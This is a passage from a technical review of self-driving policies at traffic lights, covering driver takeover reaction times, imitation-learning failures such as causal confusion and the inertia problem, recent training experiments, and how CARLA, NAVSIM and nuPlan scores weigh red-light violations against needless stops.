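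The researchers scored each set of episodes by training a simple model on it and measuring how well it predicted the policy's actions elsewhere. People who saw a high-scoring set chose the right scene more often than people who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). Because participants had to pick one scene from each pair, the result does not show how often they would take over needlessly on a real drive. In a pilot study, people gave too much weight to collisions. Those who saw a crash in the episodes tended to associate the policy with crashes, regardless of its speed or lane changes.

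People may notice a missed situation more easily if they can request clips of it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared two ways of finding a fault in a highway driving policy. Once the policy's car was next to another car in a particular lane, it began trying to hit other cars. Of the 13 graduate students who looked for the fault, five could watch up to 40 clips chosen by an algorithm for importance and variety. The other eight could request clips by describing a situation, such as starting in one lane behind another car and ending in a different lane.

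After watching two example clips, four of the five students with fixed clips included the exact trigger among their guesses, but only one gave it as a final answer, and the other three switched to a vaguer guess. Among the eight who could request clips, the number with the exact trigger rose from two to four. The groups are too small for a statistical comparison. Students with fixed clips said they could not find the scenes they needed to confirm or reject a guess, and three of them lost confidence for that reason. A tester worried about red lights could request every clip in which the car reaches one. However, the tester has to think of red lights first, and an expert must already have included them among the situations the software can search for.

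Another approach is to show drivers what the policy detects and plans while the car is driving. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator, where the car failed without warning to respond to six hazards, including a pedestrian crossing against a red light. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some neither. During a failure, the box around the hazard could be missing, or the planned path could run into the hazard.

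Drivers who saw only the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than drivers with no display, although the car failed equally often for both groups. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, but they made drivers more aware of the situation, and more aware drivers took over more often. Neither display had a significant direct effect on the number of successful takeovers. The path display raised trust in a car that was no more reliable, which is not calibrated trust, so a designer who measured only trust would probably choose the wrong display.

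Trust can also change from one scene to the next. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people watched sequences of 20 videos of automated driving. Their trust differed sharply between a video of a failure and the videos just before and after it. A single trust rating at the end of a test would miss these changes.

### How quickly drivers take over

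A driver who knows a policy's weaknesses still has to react in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover experiments, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds across studies. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports means of only 0.83 seconds for Google's test drivers and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz's, but these leave out the time needed to perceive a problem. In both sources, the times start when the car alerts the driver, and a car that has missed a red light gives no alert.

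Researchers call a failure without an alert a silent failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) cites laboratory studies in which drivers responded within about 1 to 2 seconds when they obviously needed to steer. In the paper's own simulator experiment, the car followed a bend until a constant steering error made it drift towards the edge of the road. Drivers reacted more slowly when the drift was gentler. Every trial contained some steering error, so these drivers were expecting one. A driver on an ordinary commute would probably take longer to react.

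Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested 32 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself faultlessly for almost 9 km, to build up their trust, and then drifted into the oncoming lane on a curve. All 31 drivers who had the system switched on crossed the centre line, and 29 of them had their hands off the wheel. Their steering reaction took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds that accident investigators assume for manual driving. This includes about 0.65 seconds to turn the wheel to the largest angle they reached, so they began to steer after roughly 0.8 seconds.

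In the same experiment, the car also braked hard for no reason with a truck behind it. Drivers had to press the accelerator to override the braking, and only 7 of the 32 did so before the car stopped, taking about 1.9 seconds on average. Another seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did nothing. The half of the drivers who had read instructions on overriding the system did no better than the rest. Supervision may therefore be even less effective against spurious critical situations than against missed ones, because drivers have no practice in accelerating when a car brakes and sounds a collision warning.

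When a self-driving car misses a red light, the driver has to brake. Paula and colleagues cite a German review that estimates a surprised manual driver's braking reaction time at 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. They also cite an experiment in which drivers using Level 2 assistance took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer than manual drivers to brake when the system did not respond to a braking car ahead. Together these figures suggest a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds, although another study they cite found no delay among experienced drivers who knew the system's limits.

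It is hard to measure drivers' reaction times from real-road recordings, because they rarely show when the driver noticed a problem. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers, excluding those in which the driver soon stopped for a red light. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, so the switch-off time in a car's log can't be taken as the start of the reaction. The danger can also continue after the driver takes over. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, the time to collision fell below its earlier minimum within the next five seconds.

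### What these times mean at a red light

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h and should start braking 32 m from the line to stop comfortably. If it does not, the driver can still stop at the line by braking at 8 m/s² from 12 m away. The car covers the 20 m between those two points in about 1.4 seconds, so a driver who waits to see whether the car brakes and then takes 2 seconds to react will stop almost 8 m past the line. Drivers can avoid this by watching the signal and acting early. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, one driver described taking over because the car was following another through a late yellow and did not slow down when the light turned red.

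A car that moves off from a standstill while the light is red gives the driver no approach in which to notice the problem. If it accelerates at a and the driver brakes at b after t seconds, it travels

½·a·t²·(1 + a/b)

before it stops. With an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s², this gives the following distances.

| Time until the car brakes | Speed reached | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
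| 1 second | 7 km/h | 1.3 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 11 km/h | 3.0 m |
| 2 seconds | 14 km/h | 5.3 m |
| 3 seconds | 22 km/h | 12.0 m |

A car that had stopped 1 m behind the line would cross it in every case. After a 1.5-second reaction it would typically stop on the pedestrian crossing, and after 3 seconds it could be in the path of cross traffic. The distance grows with the square of the reaction time, so doubling the reaction time quadruples the distance.

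None of the experiments above tested a car that moves off on red, so these reaction times come from other failures. Drivers could well take longer to react to a car moving off on red. It is less obviously wrong than drifting across a centre line, because cars normally pull away from traffic lights, and a driver who has looked away may assume the light has turned green. An alert as the car begins to move could shorten the delay, and US regulators are concerned about whether Tesla's system warns drivers in time. But if the policy has misclassified the light as green, the car will not give an alert unless a separate system detects the red.

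## Training experiments on red lights, green lights and following distance

A supervising driver often reacts too late when a car misses a red light, so engineers have to prevent most of these errors during training. Experiments have linked errors at signals to how training averages its results, misleading patterns in recorded drives, false objects in the input, and rewards that leave out traffic law.

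### Rare events in an average

An imitation policy learns by reducing its loss, which measures how far its planned paths are from the paths the recorded drivers took. Training averages the loss over all frames, the single moments in a recording, and in most frames the car travels at a nearly constant speed. *RedLight-VLA*, published in August 2026 by a team at the chip maker Qualcomm, reports that drivers in the real-world recordings braked hard in about 1.5% of frames and set off from rest in about 2.8%.

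Suppose a policy's planned paths are off by 0.2 m in ordinary frames and by 2 m in frames with hard braking. (These numbers are invented.) The average error is

0.985 × 0.2 + 0.015 × 2 = 0.227 m.

Halving the error in the braking frames lowers this average by 1.5 cm. Training can lower it just as much by reducing the ordinary error from 20 cm to 18.5 cm, which makes no difference to safety. Reducing the error by a metre in a braking frame could determine whether the car stops behind the line.

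The baseline policy's errors in *RedLight-VLA* fit this explanation. Near signals, its planned paths over five seconds were off by 0.34 m when the car was stationary, 0.98 m when the recorded driver was about to slow down and 1.09 m when the driver was about to speed up. The overall average was 0.73 m. Rarity is probably not the only reason for the differences, since a change of speed is harder to predict than standing still.

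### Copying a correlate of the right action

A policy can also match recorded drives closely for the wrong reason, as in Bansal and colleagues' example of a network that stops at a sign only when the car is already slowing. Researchers call this causal confusion: the policy relies on something that accompanies the right action rather than on what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A network learns from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. If the network learns to brake only when the indicator is on, it never brakes when it drives the car itself.

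Traffic signals have many such correlates. When a light turns red, the cars ahead slow down, the neighbouring lane stops and the cross traffic starts to move. A policy that has learned to brake when the car in front brakes will match the recorded driving in most frames. But it will run the red light when it is first in line, and it may stop at a green light because the next lane is queuing.

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on simpler tasks than driving, including a hopping robot and Atari games. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations, but gave one policy in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. Both policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the policies acted on their own, the one with the extra input needed many more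 demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it had a lower loss on the held-back demonstrations but scored worse in play.

This is strong evidence that a policy with a low loss can still rely on the wrong cause, because the policies in each pair differed only in the added information. However, the researchers added that information deliberately. For driving, they cite another team's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions was better at predicting held-out driving data than a policy without them, but it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own.

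To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a hypothesis about which inputs the expert responds to. The researchers then either let the network act with different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where the resulting policies disagreed most. A policy that depends on the brake indicator fails as soon as it has to act. For a car, this search needs a simulator or an expert willing to answer the queries, because a car testing a wrong hypothesis on a public road could crash.

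Researchers have since worked on narrower versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a remedy for policies that repeat their previous action, using only recorded demonstrations. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists remedies for driving that include training in reconstructed scenes, where the policy is exposed to the results of its own actions, and randomly hiding the car's past motion, as Bansal and colleagues did. The same problem affects following distance. In *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), a network that received several successive images relied too heavily on the past, and the remedy was a mask that singles out the vehicle ahead.

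According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), each version of the problem has needed its own remedy or costly live help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one version works for another. Driving models that use language may have new versions of the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that these models' better driving scores could come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language, and that standard driving measures cannot separate the two. One way to check whether a policy responds to a signal's colour would be to change only the colour of the lamp in a recorded scene and see whether the planned path changes.

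### Stopping and never restarting

A driving policy can learn a harmful correlation from the car's speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called the result the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies in the CARLA simulator to imitate an automated expert driver, using camera images and the car's speed as inputs.

At ten frames a second, a 20-second wait at a red light produces 200 frames in which the car is stationary and the expert does not accelerate. Perhaps five more frames show the car barely moving while the expert accelerates. A policy that never moves again once it has stopped is right in 200 of these 205 frames, or 98%. When it drives by itself, it stops at the first red light and stays there after the light turns green, which is a permanent green-light false stop.

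The team trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in one simulated town. They attributed a failed drive to inertia if, when time ran out, the car had been standing still without throttle for at least 8 seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. This makes sense because more recordings of the same kind contain the same link between standing still and not accelerating.

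To fix this, they made the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it had to detect visual signs of whether the car should be moving. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no other traffic, this raised the share of completed drives from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic, the share rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck.

Codevilla and colleagues also counted red lights that the improved policy crossed. The figures below are for streets without other traffic.

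| Test conditions | Training data | Drives that ran out of time | Red lights crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 10 hours | 1% | 47% |
| Familiar town and weather | 100 hours | 2% | 27% |
| New town and weather | 10 hours | 4% | 64% |
| New town and weather | 100 hours | 42% | 78% |

More data greatly reduced missed red lights in the familiar town but made both errors worse in the new one. An earlier policy that had never seen a demonstration of stopping at red crossed 82% of red lights in the new town, so the policy with 100 hours of training had learned almost nothing about lights that transferred there. Better recognition of the lamp could have reduced both errors at once. Some drives may have run out of time for other reasons, such as a wrong turn.

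Chance also affects which error a policy makes. The team trained two policies with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. One policy hit other vehicles more often, while the other completed more drives but ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when nothing threatened it. A tester who has approved a network therefore has to repeat the tests after it is retrained, even if nothing else has changed.

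These policies date from 2019 and drive far worse than current ones, but the problem persists. *RedLight-VLA* lists policies that stop well but cannot start moving again as a recurring failure of imitation learning, and therefore gives extra weight to starting from rest.

### Phantom objects in the input

Some policies receive a list or map of detected objects instead of camera images. Engineers usually tune the detector to miss as few objects as possible, so it also reports objects that do not exist. *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020) studied how these phantom objects affect a policy trained to imitate recorded drivers. When the detector reported a phantom, the recorded driver could see that the road was clear and drove on. The training data therefore pair the same input, a detected object ahead, with braking in some recordings and driving on in others.

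What a policy learns from such a conflict depends on how common each response is in the data. The team's loss was the absolute distance between the planned and recorded paths, which is minimised by planning the median path. If 30% of the objects detected at a certain distance are phantoms, the median driver brakes, so the policy will brake for every phantom. If 60% are phantoms, the median driver continues, so the policy will also ignore the real objects. False detections of red lights could teach a policy to stop needlessly or to run real red lights in the same way.

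The experiment tested only part of this argument. In CARLA, the team trained one policy on perfect object data and introduced phantoms only when they tested it. Its average speed while moving fell from 4.2 to 3.2 metres per second, and it had no collisions. This shows that phantoms make a policy too cautious if it was trained without them, but the team did not test what a policy would learn from phantoms in its training data.

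A second policy trained with phantoms and also received the detector's confidence in each object, shown by the brightness of its mark on a map. Phantoms usually had lower confidence, so the policy could learn when to ignore a detection. It kept its speed of 4.2 metres per second when phantoms were present, but 5% of its drives ended in a collision. Bühler and colleagues say the collision figures have low statistical significance. The collisions could be due to chance, or the policy may have learned to ignore some real objects.

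Discarding all detections below a confidence threshold gave a similar result, with a speed of 4.0 metres per second and collisions in 5% of drives. When the researchers also shifted the confidence scores so that the threshold no longer suited them, the speed fell to 3.9, while the policy that used the scores directly was unaffected.

The phantom signals typically lasted only two or three frames, but a false red light, such as the tail light of a bus ahead, could last much longer. The team did not use red-light violations to judge its policies, so it did not test the effect of phantom signals.

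### Three recent training experiments

Three experiments from 2026 tried to correct such errors in training. *RedLight-VLA* changes how imitation learning weights its examples and adds outputs for the signal. *DriveZero* includes a test of a reward for obeying red lights. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the British Highway Code into a reward. The three experiments' violation rates are not comparable because they count different things.

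| Experiment | What counts as a violation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| *RedLight-VLA* | The planned path crosses the stop line while the recorded driver stays behind it | Real recordings, open-loop |
| *DriveZero* | The car runs a red light in a scene where the recorded driver obeyed it | Simulation built from real recordings, closed-loop |
| Dagda and colleagues | The chosen action would break one of three coded rules shortly afterwards | Recorded simulator images, open-loop |

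### Extra weight for rare manoeuvres and outputs for the signal

The policy in *RedLight-VLA* receives the car's route, its recent motion and half a second of front-camera images. A small language model combines these inputs, and a decoder then plans a path for the next five seconds. The team made two changes to the training and left the path decoder unchanged.

The first change gives each training frame a weight between 1 and 15, based on what the recorded driver did in the following five seconds. A frame gets extra weight for braking if the driver

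- slowed by more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second,
- slowed by more than 3 m/s² at any moment, or
- lost more than 30% of the car's speed.

Matching conditions cover setting off from rest, accelerating at more than 2.5 m/s² and speeding up by more than 2 m/s. Rarer events get larger weights. If a frame meets several braking conditions, the largest weight applies. If it includes both braking and acceleration, the training multiplies the two weights, up to the limit of 15.

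Large weights would also increase the total loss, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so the training rescales all weights to average 1. For example, suppose hard braking occurs in 1.5% of frames and gets a weight of 15, while all other frames keep a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.21, so dividing by it gives the braking frames a weight of 12.4 and the others 0.83. The braking frames' share of the total weight rises from 1.5% to 19%. This puts more emphasis on learning to brake well, but each frame of ordinary driving counts 17% less than before.

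Weighting makes the important frames count more in training, but it doesn't indicate why the driver braked. The second change therefore trains the network to output whether a light governs its lane, whether that light is red or green, and the presence, distance and angle of the stop line. The network stores this information in three added slots, which the path decoder can also read. The correct answers come from the car's existing perception software, so nobody has to label the images by hand, but any mistakes in that software enter the training. The light labels also have no category for yellow, so they don't directly help the network choose between stopping and continuing when the light changes.

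On held-back frames, the network's outputs matched the perception software's reading of the light's colour in 93.7% of cases, and its estimate of the distance to the stop line was off by about 2.6 m on average. This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the decoder uses it.

The team compared four versions of the policy, all with the same network and training recordings. A red-light overshoot is defined as in the table above. A green-light false stop is a plan in which the car slows below 1 m/s even though the recorded driver kept going.

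| Version | Red-light overshoots | Green-light false stops | Speed error at the stop line | Path error near signals, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s | 0.274 m |
| Weighting only | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.264 m |
| Signal outputs only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s | 0.255 m |
| Both changes | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s | 0.247 m |

The signal outputs alone produced the whole reduction in overshoots. Adding the weighting made the car's speed at the line more accurate and may have prevented one false stop per 1,000 frames. No experiment tested the weighting alone, so its separate effect on overshoots is unknown.

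The planned paths improved more, by about 10%, but they improved just as much away from signals, so this is poor evidence that the policy handles traffic lights better. Near signals, the two changes together cut the path error by 12% when the recorded driver was about to slow down, but by only 6% when the driver was about to speed up. Away from signals, both reductions were about 12%. The policy therefore improved least at speeding up near signals, which is consistent with the rise in false stops at green lights.

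The two changes reduce overshoots from 73 to 68 among 1,000 eligible red-light frames, but raise false stops from 32 to 39 among 1,000 eligible green-light frames. Preventing five overshoots is worth adding seven false stops if an overshoot is more than 7/5 = 1.4 times as bad as a false stop.

This calculation assumes equal numbers of eligible frames of each kind. If there are twice as many green-light frames, the ratio rises to 2.8 extra false stops for each overshoot avoided. Driving into cross traffic is surely worse than 2.8 false stops, but the overshoot rate also includes plans that end half a metre past the line, which may do less harm than an unexpected stop in front of a following lorry. To judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, a tester would need to know how far past the line the car goes and how fast it crosses.

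The differences may also be too small to rely on, and the team gives no uncertainty intervals that would help readers judge this. If each version were tested on 5,000 independent red-light frames, the standard error of the difference would be about half a percentage point, as large as the reduction itself. Testing all versions on the same frames reduces this uncertainty, but using many frames from one recording increases it, because they often show the same approach to the same light and so are not independent.

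All the recordings come from one dataset. The tests were open-loop, so the 6.8% is not the rate at which a car with this policy would run red lights. A one-metre overshoot planned 30 m from the line might be corrected a moment later, or it might get worse. When trained on only 75% of the recordings, the version with both changes still had fewer overshoots than the baseline trained on all of them, but it also still made more false stops. The team suggests giving more weight to moving off at a green light as a next step.

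### A reward for obeying red lights

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may run red lights because its reward doesn't penalize it. The main driving policy in *DriveZero*, a paper published by a team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi EV in September 2026, is a clear example. It trained in simulations of recorded traffic. Its reward included a penalty of 1 for a collision, a larger penalty for leaving the road, a bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal point and a small bonus for driving well at each step, but it had no term for red lights.

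Such a reward can favour running a red light. Each step lasts a fifth of a second, and the training discounts later rewards by 1% per step. If the goal lies just beyond a red light, waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of the bonus from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.30, so driving through gains 0.2 over waiting. A collision brings a penalty of 1 and the loss of all later rewards, but if the risk of a collision is only a few per cent, running the light still has the higher expected reward.

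The team studied traffic lights in a separate, smaller training setup. Giving the policy the state of each light raised its overall driving score in all six test settings, by 0.29 to 1.86 points out of 100. Neither the reward nor the score counted red-light violations, so the policy probably used the lights to predict where other traffic would go and to avoid collisions.

The team then added a reward for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six overall scores also fell, by 1.21 to 3.14 points, with the largest drop on a set of difficult scenes.

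*DriveZero* explains that the overall score does not reflect the improvement because it leaves out red-light violations. That explains why the scores did not rise, but not why they fell. The car may have begun to stop at lights it should have passed, or it may have become worse at something unrelated to signals. A false-stop rate would help to tell which, but the paper does not report one, so the trade-off cannot be measured as it was in *RedLight-VLA*.

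The 2.03% violation rate counts only scenes in which the recorded human obeyed the light. This filter is sensible because, where the human also crossed, the recorded state of the light may be wrong or the crossing may have been legal. But if the total includes scenes without a red light, the policy's error rate at red lights is higher than 2.03%.

This policy received the state of each light directly instead of reading it from camera images, so most of its remaining violations are probably bad decisions that a better camera or detector would not prevent. The final *DriveZero* system, which drives from camera images, learned from the main policy, whose reward had no red-light term.

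### Written traffic rules as a reward

Imitation learning can also fail because the demonstrations are wrong. *DriveZero* shows scenes where the recorded human driver hesitates or stays stopped even though the road ahead looks clear. A policy that copied these drivers would learn to stop unnecessarily. Dagda and colleagues found demonstrations that broke written traffic rules, and tried to correct the policy using those rules.

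The researchers started from a general vision-language model with two billion parameters and trained it on about 20,000 images from CARLA to imitate an automated driver. They then refined it with reinforcement learning. For each image, the vision-language model proposes four actions, and a simple model of the car's motion calculates where each would put the car a short time later. A rule checker gives +1 for every applicable rule the action satisfies and −1 for every one it breaks. The reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action.

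The checker contains three rules:

- **Speed:** the car must keep below a limit that depends on the road, the weather, visibility and other road users.
- **Following distance:** the gap to the car ahead must be at least a normal stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of several factors for conditions such as a wet road.
- **Priority:** the car must begin to slow for pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations, for example at a crossing where the car's light is red.

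The experiments include no rule for stopping at a red light when nobody is crossing, so the results provide little evidence about red lights in general. The distance rule is also stricter than the safe gap that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined, because it doesn't account for the distance the car ahead needs to stop. In the earlier example of two cars at 108 km/h, it would require about 95 m instead of 39 m. Some gaps it counts as violations would be safe under their definition.

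After imitation training alone, the policy followed the distance rule in 75% to 87% of cases, depending on the conditions. Reinforcement learning added only 2 to 4 percentage points. Dagda and colleagues suggest that distance is hard to learn because it depends on what the car ahead does moment to moment.

Compliance with the other two rules improved much more. After imitation training, the policy never slowed for pedestrians as required. Reinforcement learning raised compliance with this rule to 100% in the best of three versions, and to 86–90% in the other two. The best version passed 97.6% of all checks, compared with 92.9% for the imitation policy. The imitation policy's overall pass rate hid its complete failure to yield, just as an average loss hides errors in rare frames.

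The clearest sign of faulty demonstrations came on icy roads, where the imitation policy obeyed the speed rule in only 43.6% of cases. The researchers explain that the automated driver did not always follow the rules itself, so a policy that copied it perfectly would also break them. Reinforcement learning raised compliance to 100%. The demonstrations may also explain the failure to yield, since the description of the automated driver covers reactions to red lights and obstacles ahead but not to people waiting to cross.

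The result for ice is questionable because some of the "icy" roads may have been wet. The researchers describe the recorded weather as clear or rainy, and a second vision-language model labelled the road surface from the images. If this model mistook wet roads for icy ones, the reward taught the policy to slow down for ice that did not exist, which is a response to a spurious critical situation.

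The evaluation would not reveal an error in the rule checker, because the researchers used the same checker to supply the reward and to test the policy on about 3,600 held-out images. The priority check also tests only whether the car begins to slow, so a car can pass it without stopping in time.

The researchers left one rule at a time out of the reward to find out what each contributed. They conclude that each rule mainly improves the behaviour it describes, but their results support this for following distance and not for priority. Distance violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without the distance rule. Priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the priority rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the distance rule. The policy may have learned to yield partly because all three rules reward slowing down.

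General caution would produce the same pattern. When driving straight ahead, the most compliant version braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the other two versions. The researchers regard this as safer driving, and some of the extra braking was certainly necessary. But they did not count how often the car slowed with a clear road ahead, and the reward has no term for making progress. A car that drove very slowly everywhere would pass nearly all the checks, so only the penalty for departing from the automated driver's actions discourages needless braking.

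## Simulated driving tests of learned policies

Closed-loop tests show whether a car that plans to overrun a stop line actually does so. Most benchmarks reduce the whole drive to one score, and the scoring formula determines how much a missed red light or a needless stop counts.

### The CARLA leaderboard

The CARLA leaderboard is a public ranking of policies that drive set routes in the CARLA simulator. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is R × P. R is the percentage of the route the car completes, and P is

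P = 1 / (1 + Σ c·n),

where n is the number of infractions of one kind and c is the weight of that kind. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.70, running a red light 0.40 and running a stop sign 0.25.

If a car completes its route but runs two red lights, P is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.556 and the score is 55.6. The score would be 71.4 with one violation and 45.5 with three, so each further violation lowers the score by less than the one before.

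Under the earlier formula, given in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each red-light violation multiplied the score by 0.70, so two violations reduced a perfect score from 100 to 49. CARLA replaced that formula in March 2025 because teams had discovered that a policy could score higher by stopping partway through a route. It advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

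A policy that runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route scores 10.3 under the old formula if it stops after 3 km, but only 2.8 if it finishes. Under the new formula, it scores 13.6 if it stops and 20 if it finishes. The new formula can still reward stopping early in some cases. A car that drives the first half of the route without a fault has 50 points, and if it would run three red lights in the second half, finishing would lower its score to 45.5.

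The leaderboard has no specific penalty for a false stop at a green light. A car that drives more slowly than nearby traffic receives a penalty of up to 0.4 each time it completes a quarter of the route, but one ten-second stop probably adds little, especially since the cars queuing behind it are also stationary. If the car does nothing for 180 seconds, the simulator ends the route. A car that freezes at a green light halfway through the route therefore scores at most 50, less than a car that runs two red lights and finishes.

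Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain one difficult situation, also reports a success rate. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes in time and without an infraction. Running a red light and freezing at a green one therefore both count as failures, while a short false stop does not lower the success rate.

### Benchmarks built from recorded drives

NAVSIM tests a policy on recordings of real traffic. The policy plans a path, and the simulator moves the car along it for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, as *CLOVER* (2026) describes. The main test set has 12,146 scenes.

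*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes the scoring. In version 1, the score for a scene is the product of a collision term, a term for staying on the road, and a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. None of these concerns traffic lights, so a car can run a red light without lowering its score if it keeps clear of other vehicles. Version 2 also multiplies the score by a term that is 0 if the car crosses a stop line at red and 1 otherwise.

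A needless stop lowers the score much less. *MORE* (2026) explains that NAVSIM measures progress against an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. If a car approaching a green light at 50 km/h with a clear way ahead brakes at 3 m/s², it covers 31.6 m in four seconds instead of 55.6 m, so its progress is 57%. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives progress a weight of 5 out of 16 in version 2 of NAVSIM. If everything else is perfect, the car still scores 0.87.

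In this example, one red-light violation carries the same penalty as about seven false stops. At that rate, the seven extra false stops in *RedLight-VLA* would together carry a slightly smaller penalty than one of the five overshoots that the training prevented. A developer who tuned a policy to this score would accept many needless stops in exchange for a few more correct stops.

Version 2 also excuses some violations. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), who developed it, apply a filter to every term that gives the policy full marks for a rule if the recorded human driver scored zero on that rule in the same scene. According to *CLOVER*, the filter is meant to reduce false-positive penalties. For example, if the recording shows a green light as red, the human appears to run it, and without the filter a policy that drove correctly would score zero.

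The filter also hides real errors. If the human entered 0.2 seconds after the light turned red, a policy that enters three seconds after is not penalised, although it is in much more danger. The filter can't correct the opposite labelling error, where the recording shows green but the real light was red, because neither driver appears to break the rule. *CodeWAM* (2026) notes that the check covers only the red-light regions that the evaluator represents, so a light missing from the data can't produce a violation. Developers could show how much the filter matters by reporting in how many scenes it cancelled a red-light penalty.

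Version 2 scores are not all comparable because the official leaderboard adopted a correction to the filter after some teams had published their results. *DriveFuture* (2026) therefore reports two figures.

nuPlan, another benchmark built from recorded drives, lets the policy control the car while the surrounding traffic either repeats the recording or follows a simple driving rule. Its overall score leaves out red-light violations. This affects how to read claims that a policy drives better than a human. The teacher policy in *DriveZero* averages 93.57 on nuPlan and beats a replay of the recorded human driving on all three test sets. The final camera-based system scores 95.3 on version 1 of NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. Neither score would fall if the policy ran a red light without hitting anything.

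| Score | Running a red light | Stopping at a green light with a clear way |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | Adds 0.40 to the penalty sum | Costs little unless the car blocks itself or runs out of time |
| Bench2Drive success rate | The route fails | The route fails only if the car runs out of time |
| NAVSIM version 1 | No penalty | Lost progress |
| NAVSIM version 2 | The scene scores zero unless the human also broke the rule | Lost progress |
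| nuPlan overall score | No penalty | Lost progress |

None of these scores separates false stops from other causes of slow driving. A tester who wants both error rates per signal approach has to calculate them from the recorded drives.

### Red-light rates of recent policies

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* compares three policies trained by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of themselves. One is Gigaflow, from 2025. The other two are the paper's own and differ in the type of network. The results below are for Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.6 km. The paper does not state the unit for violations, but the figures appear to be events per kilometre, as on CARLA's leaderboard.

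| Policy | Driving score | Route completed | Red-light violations | Times blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 92 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 23 | 67% | 2.82 | 0.40 |
| Deep Sets | 18 | 36% | 0.18 | 1.36 |

At 0.04 red-light violations per kilometre, Gigaflow would run about two red lights in one pass over all 36 routes. The Transformer policy has almost 16 times as many red-light violations as the Deep Sets policy, but the driving score alone would hide this difference. The Transformer policy scores higher, mainly because it gets stuck less often and so completes more of each route.

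These policies receive the colour of each light directly from the simulator, so their results do not measure how well a car recognises the colour itself. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, tested four older policies that have to recognise the light from camera images, three of which also use lidar. They used Leaderboard 1.0 and 120 routes divided into four sets. Depending on the set, Transfuser committed between 0.0 and 0.21 red-light violations per kilometre, and InterFuser between 0.11 and 0.69. The highest rates were 1.71 for MILE and 2.89 for LMDrive. For comparison, the newer planner that Wintel and colleagues tested had a rate of 0.12 before they added their stopping rule.

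Red-light violations per kilometre also depend on how many signals are on the route and how many are red when the car arrives. A policy with 0.1 violations per kilometre fails to obey 2% of red lights if it meets five per kilometre, but 20% if it meets one every two kilometres.

### Driving errors and counting errors

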